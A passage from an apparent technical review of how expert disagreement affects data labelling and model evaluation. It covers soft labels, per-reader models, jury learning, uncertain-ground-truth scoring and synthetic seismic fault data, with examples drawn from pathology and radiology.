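Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on doctors or geologists, and the look-alike growth would be a hard case for it. A pathologist who mistakes the growth for cancer gives the growth the same high score as a real cancer. If every pathologist made this mistake, the scores could not be used to distinguish it from a correct diagnosis.

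### Deciding whether another check is worthwhile

Yang and colleagues propose JABER, a method for checking an existing label. After each check, it calculates whether to accept the label, ask another person or model to inspect it, obtain a new label, send the case to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. Most methods of this kind keep only a probability that the label is right. JABER keeps a probability for each combination of whether the label is right and whether the checkers share a bias.

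In its model, the probability that a check supports the current label is

P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^−(±w + Δ))

where *w* is the strength of the check, with a plus sign if the label is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Δ is the push from any shared bias, and is positive if the bias favours the label. Suppose *w* is 1 and an active bias adds 2. A correct label with no bias passes a check with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. For a wrong label that the bias favours, the exponent is −(−1 + 2), which is also −1, so the probability is again 73%.

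These checks cannot distinguish the two explanations, however many are collected. If seven of ten checkers support the label, a method that assumes no bias would raise the probability that the label is right from 50% to about 98%. With a thousand checks and the same share of support, the method would put that probability at almost 100%, even if the label were wrong.

Asking someone to label the case again without seeing the current label can break the tie. Suppose this reduces the strength of the bias from 2 to 0.5. The new label would still match a correct, unbiased label 73% of the time, but it would match a wrong, biased one only 38% of the time. Whether relabelling weakens the bias depends on what causes it. Hiding a colleague's diagnosis prevents the new reader from anchoring on it, but doesn't correct a misconception that both readers learned from the same textbook.

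The reported gains were modest. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, tracking the combinations cut the total cost of checks, mistakes and unresolved cases by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead instead of one cut that cost by 10.05%. In a test with real language models on FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, JABER made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than the version with separate tracking.

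To use JABER, a project must list the possible biases in advance and identify a visible cue for each, such as one answer being longer than the other. It must also estimate how likely each bias is and how strongly it affects each kind of check. The method is optimal only if those estimates are right. A project may be able to get accurate estimates for a well-studied bias such as favouring long answers, but pathologists A and B did not know they were misreading the look-alike growth, so they could not have listed that error.

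## Keeping the disagreement in the training data

Aggregation usually leaves one label per case, so a model trained on the result cannot learn which cases the experts disagreed on. Disagreement-preserving labelling keeps the spread of opinions, or each expert's labels, for training.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct thing for a model to learn, not a noisy estimate of one hidden answer. Classifiers already output a probability for every class, but developers usually train them on a single class per case. If a photograph could reasonably show a cat or a dog, a model that assigns all the probability to either one misrepresents the photograph.

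The argument applies better to atypia than to mammography. When a growth lies near the boundary between two diagnoses, a 60/40 split among pathologists may be the most accurate description anyone can give, and a doctor who saw it would know to be careful. But if 60% of radiologists would recall a woman after a mammogram, her chance of having cancer could still be 5%.

### Soft labels

Suppose ten pathologists read a breast biopsy, and six diagnose atypia and four carcinoma in situ. A majority vote gives the hard label "atypia". The soft label is 0.6 for atypia and 0.4 for carcinoma in situ. If the model gives atypia a probability of *q*, its cross-entropy loss is −log *q* with the hard label and −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*) with the soft one:

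| Model's probability of atypia | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The hard label pushes the model towards 1.0. With the soft label, cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs the share of readers who chose each diagnosis, which is 0.6 for atypia and 0.4 for carcinoma in situ.

Suppose nine of the ten overlook a small patch of invasive cancer in another biopsy and diagnose carcinoma in situ. The soft label gives 0.9 to the wrong diagnosis, and a model that learns the label well will do the same. Soft labels do not correct errors that most of the experts share. If all ten miss the cancer, the soft label is identical to the hard one.

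The soft label does keep the tenth pathologist's answer, so a project could send every biopsy with at least one vote for invasive cancer to another reader, though most of those votes might be mistakes. Suppose this shared miss affects 10 of 1,000 biopsies, none of the others contains invasive cancer, and each reader has a 2% chance of wrongly diagnosing it in any of them. About 181 of the other 990 would then have at least one mistaken vote, so the project would recheck 191 biopsies to find 10 missed cancers. That is a lot of rereading, but majority-vote labels would not have recorded the dissenting vote on any of those 10.

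### Tests on photographs and text

Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on soft labels and on majority labels for three tasks. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each model's probabilities were from the shares of annotators who chose each label. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. In the biopsy example, a model that gives atypia a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.98 − 0.67 = 0.31.

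| Task | Opinions per item | Divergence with majority labels | Divergence with soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Rating politeness | 6.7 on average | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |

The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The three reductions in the table average about 20%. Accuracy, which here means matching the majority, rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and did not change significantly on the other two.

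A lower divergence is not very surprising, because a model trained to reproduce the spread of opinions should come closer to it than one trained on something else. Label smoothing, which needs no extra readers, might do as well. It moves the same share of probability from the hard label to the other classes in every case. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared the two methods on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 opinions each.

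Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the share of annotators who chose each label, though not as close as soft labels did. It did not help the model identify ambiguous pairs. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels and 0.45–0.49 across five strengths of smoothing. Soft labels still did better when Kohli trained the model on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested it against labels from the other 20.

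Training on individual votes can bring the same benefit as putting fractions in the label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, gave the model one person's vote per image at a time and changed the vote as training went on. Over many rounds, the average loss is the same as with a soft label. They tested this on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. The loss against the full spread of human answers was 0.73 after training on majority labels, and 0.51 with either soft labels or one randomly drawn vote per round.

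With only five votes kept per image, training on single votes did slightly better than training on soft labels, with a loss of about 0.56 compared with 0.59. This advantage is tentative because each version was run only five times. A soft label built from five votes can be far from the distribution of all the votes, and the advantage of single votes was larger where it was.

The majority vote therefore loses the information, and hard labels can preserve disagreement if they come from different readers. If a hospital assigned each biopsy to one pathologist at random, a model trained on enough similar biopsies could still learn that 60% of pathologists would diagnose atypia. But the records could not show whether any particular biopsy was contested.

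### Tests in pathology

Evidence from medicine is thinner. Hong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *RaLMPH*, had six pathologists label 698 colon slides by dividing a probability of 1 among seven diagnoses. They tested the resulting models on 684 other slides for which the experts had agreed on a diagnosis, using two kinds of network:

| Training labels | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network |
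|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| Soft labels | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| One model per pathologist, averaged | 61.7% | 68.0% |
| RaLMPH | 62.7% | 71.8% |

Soft labels did a little better than majority voting, but results for the same method often varied by two to four percentage points between runs. On two public collections with simulated experts, soft labels were less accurate than majority voting in three of four comparisons. The simulated opinions were scattered randomly around the right answer, so their spread was a poor guide to which slides were ambiguous, which may be why preserving it did not help.

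RaLMPH, the method Hong and colleagues propose, adjusts the soft label of a disputed slide using similar slides. It gives more weight to pathologists whose labels on those slides were closest to the group's average. This could reduce the influence of someone who is careless with a particular kind of growth, but it would also reduce the influence of pathologist C from the earlier example, the only one to recognise the harmless look-alikes.

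Soft labels may help more with a model's confidence than with its accuracy. *SCALE* (2026) describes earlier work on MHIST, a collection of tissue images, in which researchers softened the labels more when pathologists agreed less. The model's confidence then matched its accuracy much better.

Such tests need each reader's individual answers, which medical datasets often leave out. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulated dermatologists' readings of skin photographs because the full set of real readings was not public. The simulation gave every photograph with the same consensus diagnosis the same chance of being confused with another disease, so it left out the differences between clear and ambiguous photographs that soft labels are supposed to capture.

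### A model of each reader

A soft label shows that four pathologists diagnosed carcinoma in situ but not which four. If the same four always choose the more serious diagnosis, the split may reflect their threshold more than anything unusual about the biopsy. Keeping each reader's labels separate allows a model to learn these habits. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of language research, describe three ways to do this:

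| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Error table per reader | Cases and each reader's labels | An estimated true answer, plus a table of each reader's typical mistakes |
| Separate output per reader | Cases and each reader's labels | A predicted answer for every reader |
| Reader profile | Cases, each reader's labels and sometimes facts about the reader | A predicted answer for any reader with a profile |

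The error table builds the Dawid–Skene approach into the model. Suppose the network gives a biopsy a 0.8 probability of atypia and 0.2 of carcinoma in situ, and one pathologist diagnoses carcinoma in situ in 30% of atypia cases and 90% of true carcinoma in situ cases. The model then predicts a 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 chance that this pathologist will diagnose carcinoma in situ. During training, the software compares these predictions with the labels the readers gave and adjusts both the network and the tables. This method keeps track of which reader gave each label, but it still assumes that every case has one true answer, so it treats genuine ambiguity as error.

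With separate outputs, one network processes the image, and a small final layer for each reader predicts that reader's label. Training adjusts each reader's layer only on the cases that reader labelled. Profiles replace these layers with a short list of learned numbers for each reader, and work better when thousands of people have labelled a few cases each. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models share some of what they learn about the task across readers without treating the readers as identical.

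*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of this kind on ratings from ten people, who each judged 4,300 city photographs for qualities such as safety and liveliness. The model predicted an individual's rating correctly 58–64% of the time, depending on the quality, compared with 52–59% for PADL, an earlier method.

Per-reader models can also fill in missing opinions. In a second dataset, 13 people labelled the emotions in video clips. After Zhang and colleagues hid 40% of the test labels, a vote among the remaining labels matched the full vote 81% of the time. Adding the model's predictions for the hidden labels raised this to 88%. But these predictions add no new examination of the case. If a pathologist usually mistakes a certain growth for cancer, the model will repeat that mistake on cases the pathologist never saw.

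### Several plausible outlines

Soft labels can be misleading when readers draw shapes, because pixel probabilities don't show whether two shapes are alternatives or occur together. Suppose five interpreters look for faults at two places, A and B. If three draw a fault only at A and the other two only at B, the soft labels are 0.6 for the pixels along A and 0.4 for those along B. The labels would be the same if two interpreters had drawn both faults, one had drawn only A, and two had drawn neither.

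A model that generates several complete outlines can preserve this distinction. The best-known example, the Probabilistic U-Net, uses the image and a set of random numbers to draw one complete outline. New random numbers give another outline. In the first case, a well-trained model would draw the fault at A about 60% of the time and at B about 40%, but never at both at once.

*Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents ProSeg, a model that can link its outlines to particular experts, unlike the Probabilistic U-Net. It has one hidden variable for an expert's habits and another for the ambiguity of the image. A user can choose an expert and generate several outlines that this person might have drawn.

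Liu and colleagues tested ProSeg on MRI scans of 120 patients with cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat. Four radiologists had outlined every tumour. The table shows how closely the models' outlines overlapped with each radiologist's own, where 100% is a perfect match:

| Radiologist | Model trained only on that radiologist | ProSeg, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 87.5% |
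| 2 | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 80.8% |

Training on all four radiologists' labels made the model better at matching each radiologist, probably because they agreed on much of what a tumour looks like. The model trained only on radiologist 4's labels matched radiologist 1 (78.8%) better than it matched radiologist 4, perhaps because radiologist 4 was less consistent.

Liu and colleagues also used 1,609 images from LIDC-IDRI, the lung scan collection. Twelve radiologists had shared the work of outlining the nodules, so the team sorted the four outlines of each nodule by size and assigned them to four virtual readers, one of whom always had the largest outline. ProSeg's average overlap was higher than for the throat tumours, at 90.3% compared with 82.1%. But each virtual reader could combine outlines from several radiologists, so the score is weak evidence of how well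 ProSeg can imitate a particular one.

Neither test used an independent ground truth. If all four radiologists made the same mistake, the model's range of outlines could appear to cover the full uncertainty while leaving out the correct outline.

Fault interpretation seems well suited to these models, but the data are hard to find. CRACKS keeps each person's labels separate, but most of its labellers are novices, so a model of the variation in its labels would mostly learn how novices differ. Labellers could also mark areas where they were sure there was no fault and leave the rest blank, which preserves one useful kind of doubt. Prabhushankar and colleagues did not use these marks in their experiments.

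*Effective Data Selection for Seismic Interpretation through Disagreement* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) used neural networks in place of several interpreters. It compared how two networks represented the same seismic section, and used the areas where they differed to choose which sections an expert should label next. This improved the models' overlap with the reference labels by up to 12%. But two networks may differ because they were trained on too few examples, so their disagreement is a poor guide to where geologists would disagree.

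### Choosing whose judgement counts

A model that predicts individual readers still has to produce a decision. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user decide whose predicted opinions to combine. The method works in four steps:

1. Developers train a model to predict how each labeller in the dataset would judge a new case.
2. The user sets the make-up of a jury, such as how many seats go to each group of labellers.
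3. The software repeatedly fills the seats with random labellers from those groups and averages their predicted answers.
4. It takes the median of those averages as the verdict, and the user can examine how different juries would have voted.

Suppose such a model predicts that 70% of dermatopathologists and 30% of general pathologists would call a thin growth melanoma. For a jury of nine dermatopathologists and three general pathologists, the average prediction for melanoma would be (9 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.6. With three dermatopathologists and nine general pathologists, it would be 0.4, so the verdict changes although the growth and the model's predictions for each group are the same.

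Majority voting involves the same kind of choice but hides it, because the threshold depends on whom the project happened to recruit. A jury makes the choice visible and easy to change. However, users can't tell from the jury which threshold would save more patients, and they could keep adjusting the seats until the model gave the answer they wanted. The model also needs enough labels from each group to predict that group's judgments well. Xu and Jurgens warn that with few labels from a group, a model may rely on stereotypes about its members.

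*ProSona* (2025) applies a similar idea to outlines on medical images. Users describe an expert's style in words, and the model draws an outline in that style or in a blend of several experts' styles.

### What it costs

Soft labels require several readers per case, and small panels measure disagreement badly. If 60% of pathologists would diagnose atypia and 40% carcinoma in situ, three randomly chosen readers will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), which makes a contested case look clear.

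Kohli measured how many annotators a model needs by training on random subsets of the 100 opinions. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-person soft labels each subset achieved:

| Annotators per item | Closeness to the annotators' shares | Recognising which items are ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

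These figures come from sentence pairs with three possible answers, so medicine may need a different number of readers. Still, the colon study's six readers per slide and LIDC-IDRI's four per scan may be too few to identify the ambiguous cases reliably.

Asking each reader for more information could reduce the cost. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes earlier methods in which each reader gives the most likely class and its probability, the next most likely class, and a class they would rule out. People often struggle to give accurate probabilities. Their answers also record only the doubts they have, so the nine pathologists who overlooked the cancer might all have given it a probability of zero.

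With a fixed budget, more readers per case means fewer cases. A project that can pay for 10,000 readings could have ten pathologists read each of 1,000 biopsies or one pathologist read each of 10,000. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so those results do not show which option would produce the better model.

A different shortage limits per-reader models, which need many labels from the same person. In LIDC-IDRI, 12 radiologists produced four readings of each of 1,018 scans, about 340 scans each on average. Zhang and colleagues list several sets of medical images with only 24 to 55 cases per reader. When they removed 40% of the labels from their own data, their model's accuracy fell by about a fifth.

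Keeping every annotator's answer means keeping their mistakes too. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators in four language tasks contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, and they warn that disagreement can come from confusion or fatigue as well as from real differences in interpretation. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, found both kinds of disagreement when people looked for unstated assumptions in 1,482 political tweets. Soft labels still outperformed majority labels in their preliminary experiments, with the largest gains on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most.

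The M-Path pathologists changed their own diagnoses so often that much of the spread in a soft label built from their readings would come from inconsistency. A patient's doctor could mistake that spread for a sign that the biopsy is ambiguous. A second reading of the slide by the same pathologists would show how much of the spread is inconsistency. If the six who diagnosed atypia and the four who diagnosed carcinoma in situ mostly repeat their diagnoses, the 60/40 split reflects a stable difference between them, but if many change their diagnoses, it mostly reflects how each of them happened to read the slide that day.

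## Scoring models when the experts disagree

In Singh and colleagues' tests, soft labels brought models closer to the spread of annotators' answers on all three tasks, but made them better at matching the majority on only one. Which labelling method looks better can therefore depend on whether the score measures how closely a model reproduces the spread of answers, as KL divergence does, or how often it picks the most popular one.

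Suppose a large group of pathologists judges 100 skin growths. Model A has learned from their majority votes and Model B from their soft labels:

| Growths | Pathologists who say "malignant" | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clear cancers | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 25 clear moles | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 contested growths | 60% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 10 other contested growths | 60% | 0.99 | 0.45 |
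| 10 harmless look-alikes | 90% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, Model A matches the majority on all 100 growths and Model B on 90. But Model A's average divergence from the pathologists' shares is 0.49, and Model B's is 0.01. A developer would choose majority labels if they reported only the first score and soft labels if they reported only the second.

Both models wrongly classify the ten look-alikes as malignant, but this doesn't worsen either score. Model C is identical to Model B except that it gives the look-alikes a 0.05 probability of malignancy. It is the only one of the three to get them right, yet it does worse than Model B on both scores, because it matches the majority on only 80 growths and its divergence rises to 0.25. As Gitau points out, 94% accuracy against a panel's labels does not mean the model is right about 94% of patients.

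### Replacing the fixed answer with a distribution

Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues noted in *Discrepancy Ratio* that most early work on expert disagreement dealt with noisy training labels. This early work left open how to score the finished model. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues studied that problem in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), using four classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions.

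In their dataset, several dermatologists had each ranked the possible diagnoses for a case. The usual procedure gives a condition a weight of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third, then treats the condition with the highest total as the correct answer. In one case with six dermatologists, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, scores 3.5 and melanoma scores 3.33 (if tied conditions share a rank). A classifier that suggested haemangioma but not melanoma would be scored as fully correct on this case.

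Stutz and colleagues replace the fixed answer as follows:

1. A statistical model draws a set of probabilities for the conditions that could plausibly have produced the dermatologists' lists. The less the researchers trust the lists, the more these draws vary.
2. The condition with the highest probability in that draw counts as the correct answer, and the software checks whether the classifier suggested it.
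3. The software repeats this 1,000 times and averages the results.

In the haemangioma case, one classifier's top three suggestions left out melanoma. They included the correct answer in 70% of draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second classifier listed both haemangioma and melanoma, and its suggestions included the correct answer in 100% and 99% of draws, respectively.

At a medium level of trust, the top condition changed between draws in at least a quarter of the cases. The team measured accuracy as how often a classifier's top three suggestions included the answer. A classifier's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws, and it was usually higher when scored against a fixed answer than when averaged over draws. When the team required a classifier to name exactly the two or three most likely conditions, accuracy fell much further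 and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level. This undermines accuracy on high-risk cases, a common safety measure, because it is unclear which cases are high-risk.

*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023) found a similar problem with classifiers that return a set of diagnoses designed to contain the right one a certain share of the time. Classifiers calibrated on voted labels to do so 72% of the time fell short by an average of 10% when tested against the experts' own annotations.

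The results depend on how far the researchers trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of levels. They also discussed the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. The check was informal, but it suggests that much of the disagreement reflected real ambiguity. The method does not help when the dermatologists share an error. If all six mistake a melanoma for a haemangioma, nearly every draw will contain that error.

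### Counting a disputed image on both sides

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, propose a simpler change. The ordinary AUC treats every image as either positive or negative. In their soft version, an image that 60% of experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive image and 0.4 of a negative one:

soft AUC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺n⁻)

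Here *p* is the share of experts who call an image positive, and the sum covers every pair in which the model scored image *j* above image *i*. n⁺ and n⁻ are the sums of *p* and 1 − *p* over all images. Even a perfect model cannot reach 1 if experts disagree about some images, because those images count partly as positive and partly as negative.

The team trained simple classifiers on top of four standard image networks and tested them on skin images and chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts in CheXpert, a public X-ray collection with eight expert opinions per test image, the order changed:

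| Network | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.732 | 0.678 |
| VGG-16 | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| ViT-base | 0.632 | 0.616 |

VGG-16, the oldest of these designs, rose from third place to first. Lionetti and colleagues also rescored ten entries from a public CheXpert leaderboard. For enlarged hearts, the leading entry fell to sixth and the fourth-place entry rose to first. But the ten soft scores ranged only from 0.822 to 0.836, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

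Lionetti and colleagues resampled the expert opinions 1,000 times to test how much the rankings depended on which experts took part. The soft version of the AUC gave significantly steadier rankings on three of nine tasks. A soft version of average precision, which gives more weight to the images the model ranks highest, did so on eight of nine. They did not test whether training on soft labels would improve a model's soft scores, so their results concern only how to score models.

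### When an expert looks like a coin toss

Disputed cases can also hide how much worse a model is than an expert. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that if three of five radiologists see a finding, another radiologist has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. On 100 such images, that radiologist would be expected to score 60%, only 10 points more than someone guessing by coin toss. The radiologist's chance of scoring at least 80% would be about 1 in 60,000, compared with 99% if nine in ten radiologists agreed on each image.

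The team tested this on 500 CheXpert X-rays, using the majority of five radiologists as the reference. They scored three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models. These are the results for detecting support devices, such as tubes:

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
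| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The radiologists' lead over both models was 26 points on the unanimous X-rays but only 5–7 points on the most disputed ones. Gemini 2.5 also seemed to beat its successor, Gemini 3, on disputed X-rays, although Gemini 3 was better where the radiologists agreed.

One of the paper's most striking examples is weaker than it looks. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 score was within 2 points of the radiologists' overall, but 35 points behind on the 162 X-rays where the experts were unanimous. F1 combines how many findings a reader detects with how many of its alarms are correct. Only about six of those 162 X-rays (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart, so a few errors could change the score a lot. On plain accuracy, the gap was 7 points.

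Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is good advice because the mix of cases in a test set can change unintentionally. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) needed complete opinions from three dermatologists for each case, and problems in reconstructing them from the public data cut 318 usable cases to 78. The dermatologists were less confident about those 78 than about the 240 excluded cases. By the coin-toss argument, selecting such cases makes it harder to tell a good reader from a poor one.

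However, this kind of report would not reveal errors that the experts share. In the example of the 100 growths, it would put the look-alikes among the more certain cases and count Model C's correct answers on them as errors.

### Steadier rankings

A ranking of AI systems that changes whenever a few annotators leave is a poor basis for choosing one. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method designed to keep rankings stable. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it estimates an error table for each annotator, but it scores each response from the probabilities of the possible labels instead of picking one label. A right response earns one point and a partly right one earns half, so a response with a 0.2 probability of being wrong, 0.3 of being partly right and 0.5 of being right earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 of a point. A system's score is its average over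 all items.

The team removed annotators at random and checked how well each method's ranking matched the one it gave with all annotators included. On MT-Bench, where 65 people had judged responses from six language models, annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. STABLEVAL's rankings were the most stable on this dataset, followed by those from Dawid and Skene's method and then majority voting. On two datasets with more agreement, all three methods were perfectly stable, though each dataset included only two systems. On a small set of medical summaries, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the other two.

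A stable ranking can be wrong, since a method that ignored the annotators and always gave the same ranking would be perfectly stable. In simulations where Bonagiri and colleagues knew the right answers, Dawid and Skene's method came closest to those answers, STABLEVAL came second and majority voting came last. Like Dawid and Skene's method, STABLEVAL assumes that annotators make errors independently, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases would violate this assumption. STABLEVAL, too, could therefore penalise pathologist C from the earlier example.

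### Does expert agreement cap a model's performance?

Researchers often claim that a model cannot do better than the agreement between its annotators. They reason that if two radiologists agree on 80% of scans, a model that matches them on 80% has reached the limit.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two readers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A perfect model would agree with each reader 80% of the time, because only the reader would make mistakes.

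Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two noisy annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and a simple model learned from these labels. On new examples, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while their kappa with each other was 0.16. The model could agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other when they relied on information it did not receive. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that had exceeded inter-annotator agreement.

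There is a different cap, on how often a model can match a randomly chosen pathologist. If 60% of pathologists call a growth malignant, no single answer can match a randomly chosen pathologist more than 60% of the time. Over the 100 growths in the opening example, the best possible model would match one 0.5 × 100% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 83% of the time. Two randomly chosen pathologists would agree only 79% of the time, so their agreement rate is not the limit even by this measure.

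Small panels make this cap look too high. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the problem for emotion labels. If the true split is 60/40 and there are only three readers, the most popular answer gets 76% of the votes on average, because three readers often all agree by chance.

None of these limits applies to accuracy against the truth. On a yes-or-no question, if 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that copies every labelling error scores 100%. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a set of telephone recordings for detecting when a speaker has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct and warns that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. The estimate comes from one listener and 197 clips, but the best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were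 not yet limiting its score.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows when a score against human labels can prove that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. The annotators' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. If pairs of annotators in a large group agree on 81% of cases, their average accuracy is at most √0.81 = 90%. A model that matches the annotators' combined labels on 93% of cases must then be at least 93% accurate, and so better than the average annotator, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than it repeats the wrong one.

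That condition fails when experts make the same mistakes. In the opening example, the pathologists' 79% agreement means their average accuracy can be at most 89%. Model A matches the majority every time, so the calculation would put its accuracy at 100%, even though it misdiagnoses all ten look-alikes.

Models and experts seem to struggle with the same images. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained 25 networks on close-up images of skin growths and found more images that every network got wrong than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. Their agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, was 0.08 on the difficult images and 0.61 on the others. Blur explained some of the failures. Some of the reference labels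 may also have been wrong, since images on which every network contradicts the label are more likely to be mislabelled.

### Which approach suits which situation

Combining opinions and keeping the disagreement suit different kinds of question:

| Situation | Combining opinions into one label | Keeping the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A fact exists and errors are random | Removes most of the errors | Mostly records slips |
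| A fact exists and errors are shared | Repeats the error and loses any dissent | Repeats the error but keeps any dissent |
| The category is ambiguous | Hides how close the case was | Shows how close the case was |
| The question is one of values | Lets the largest group decide | Shows who disagrees, but leaves open whose view should count |

The case for combining opinions when errors are random rests on Condorcet's mathematics and on simulations, including those by Bonagiri and colleagues and most of Hong and colleagues' comparisons with simulated experts. Results from the CRACKS fault labels also support combining opinions, although that test measured agreement with a single geophysicist.

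The evidence on shared errors is mainly mathematical. Li and Cai prove that neither approach can correct an error that every labeller makes. If a minority is right, keeping its answers at least lets someone check them, and the "surprisingly popular" rule can sometimes identify the right one. No published experiment seems to train models on both kinds of label and test them against an independent truth on cases where experts share a mistake.

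The best evidence on ambiguous categories comes from text and photographs, and the clearest result is Kohli's, on recognising ambiguous sentence pairs. In pathology, Hong and colleagues found small gains on colon slides, but the experts had agreed on the test slides, so the result is weak evidence about ambiguous cases. No similar comparison seems to exist for seismic interpretation.

Questions of values have no correct answer to average towards, but careless answers still need removing. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to discard careless labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. On synthetic data, this recovered each group's intended answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. Nobody seems to have tested it on radiologists or pathologists, although their work involves values too. Whether to recall a woman after a doubtful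 mammogram depends partly on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. A test can measure how well a model predicts each radiologist's decision, but not which radiologist the model should follow.

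## Checking labels against evidence from outside the panel

Votes alone are not enough to tell whether a panel is right or shares an error. Methods such as Dawid and Skene's get round this only by assuming how the readers' errors are related. Statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate medical tests without a test they can treat as correct. *Latent Class Analysis*, which covers tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, describes simulations in which different assumptions led to substantially different estimates of the tests' accuracy. With ten or fewer tests, the data were rarely enough to tell which assumption was right. One remedy is to establish the truth for some of the cases, which is called a partial gold standard.

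### Training on simulated faults

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Synthetic Data Sets to Train an End-to-End Convolutional Neural Network*, did without human labels altogether. They considered hand labelling slow and subjective, and worried that missed or misplaced faults would mislead the network. Instead, they wrote a program that generates three-dimensional seismic images in four steps:

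1. Start with flat layers that reflect sound with random strengths.
2. Bend and tilt the layers by random amounts.
3. Cut them with more than five flat fault surfaces, and shift the rock along each one.
4. Blur the result as a real sound wave would, and add random noise.

The program sets the position of every fault, so it can also generate the labels. The team made FaultSeg3D this way, with 200 images for training and 20 for validation. On a simulated test image, the trained network found the faults more accurately than seven conventional methods. It also seemed to do better on real surveys, but nobody knew where the true faults were. *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (2026) credits this work with establishing simulated data as the basis for training three-dimensional fault detectors.

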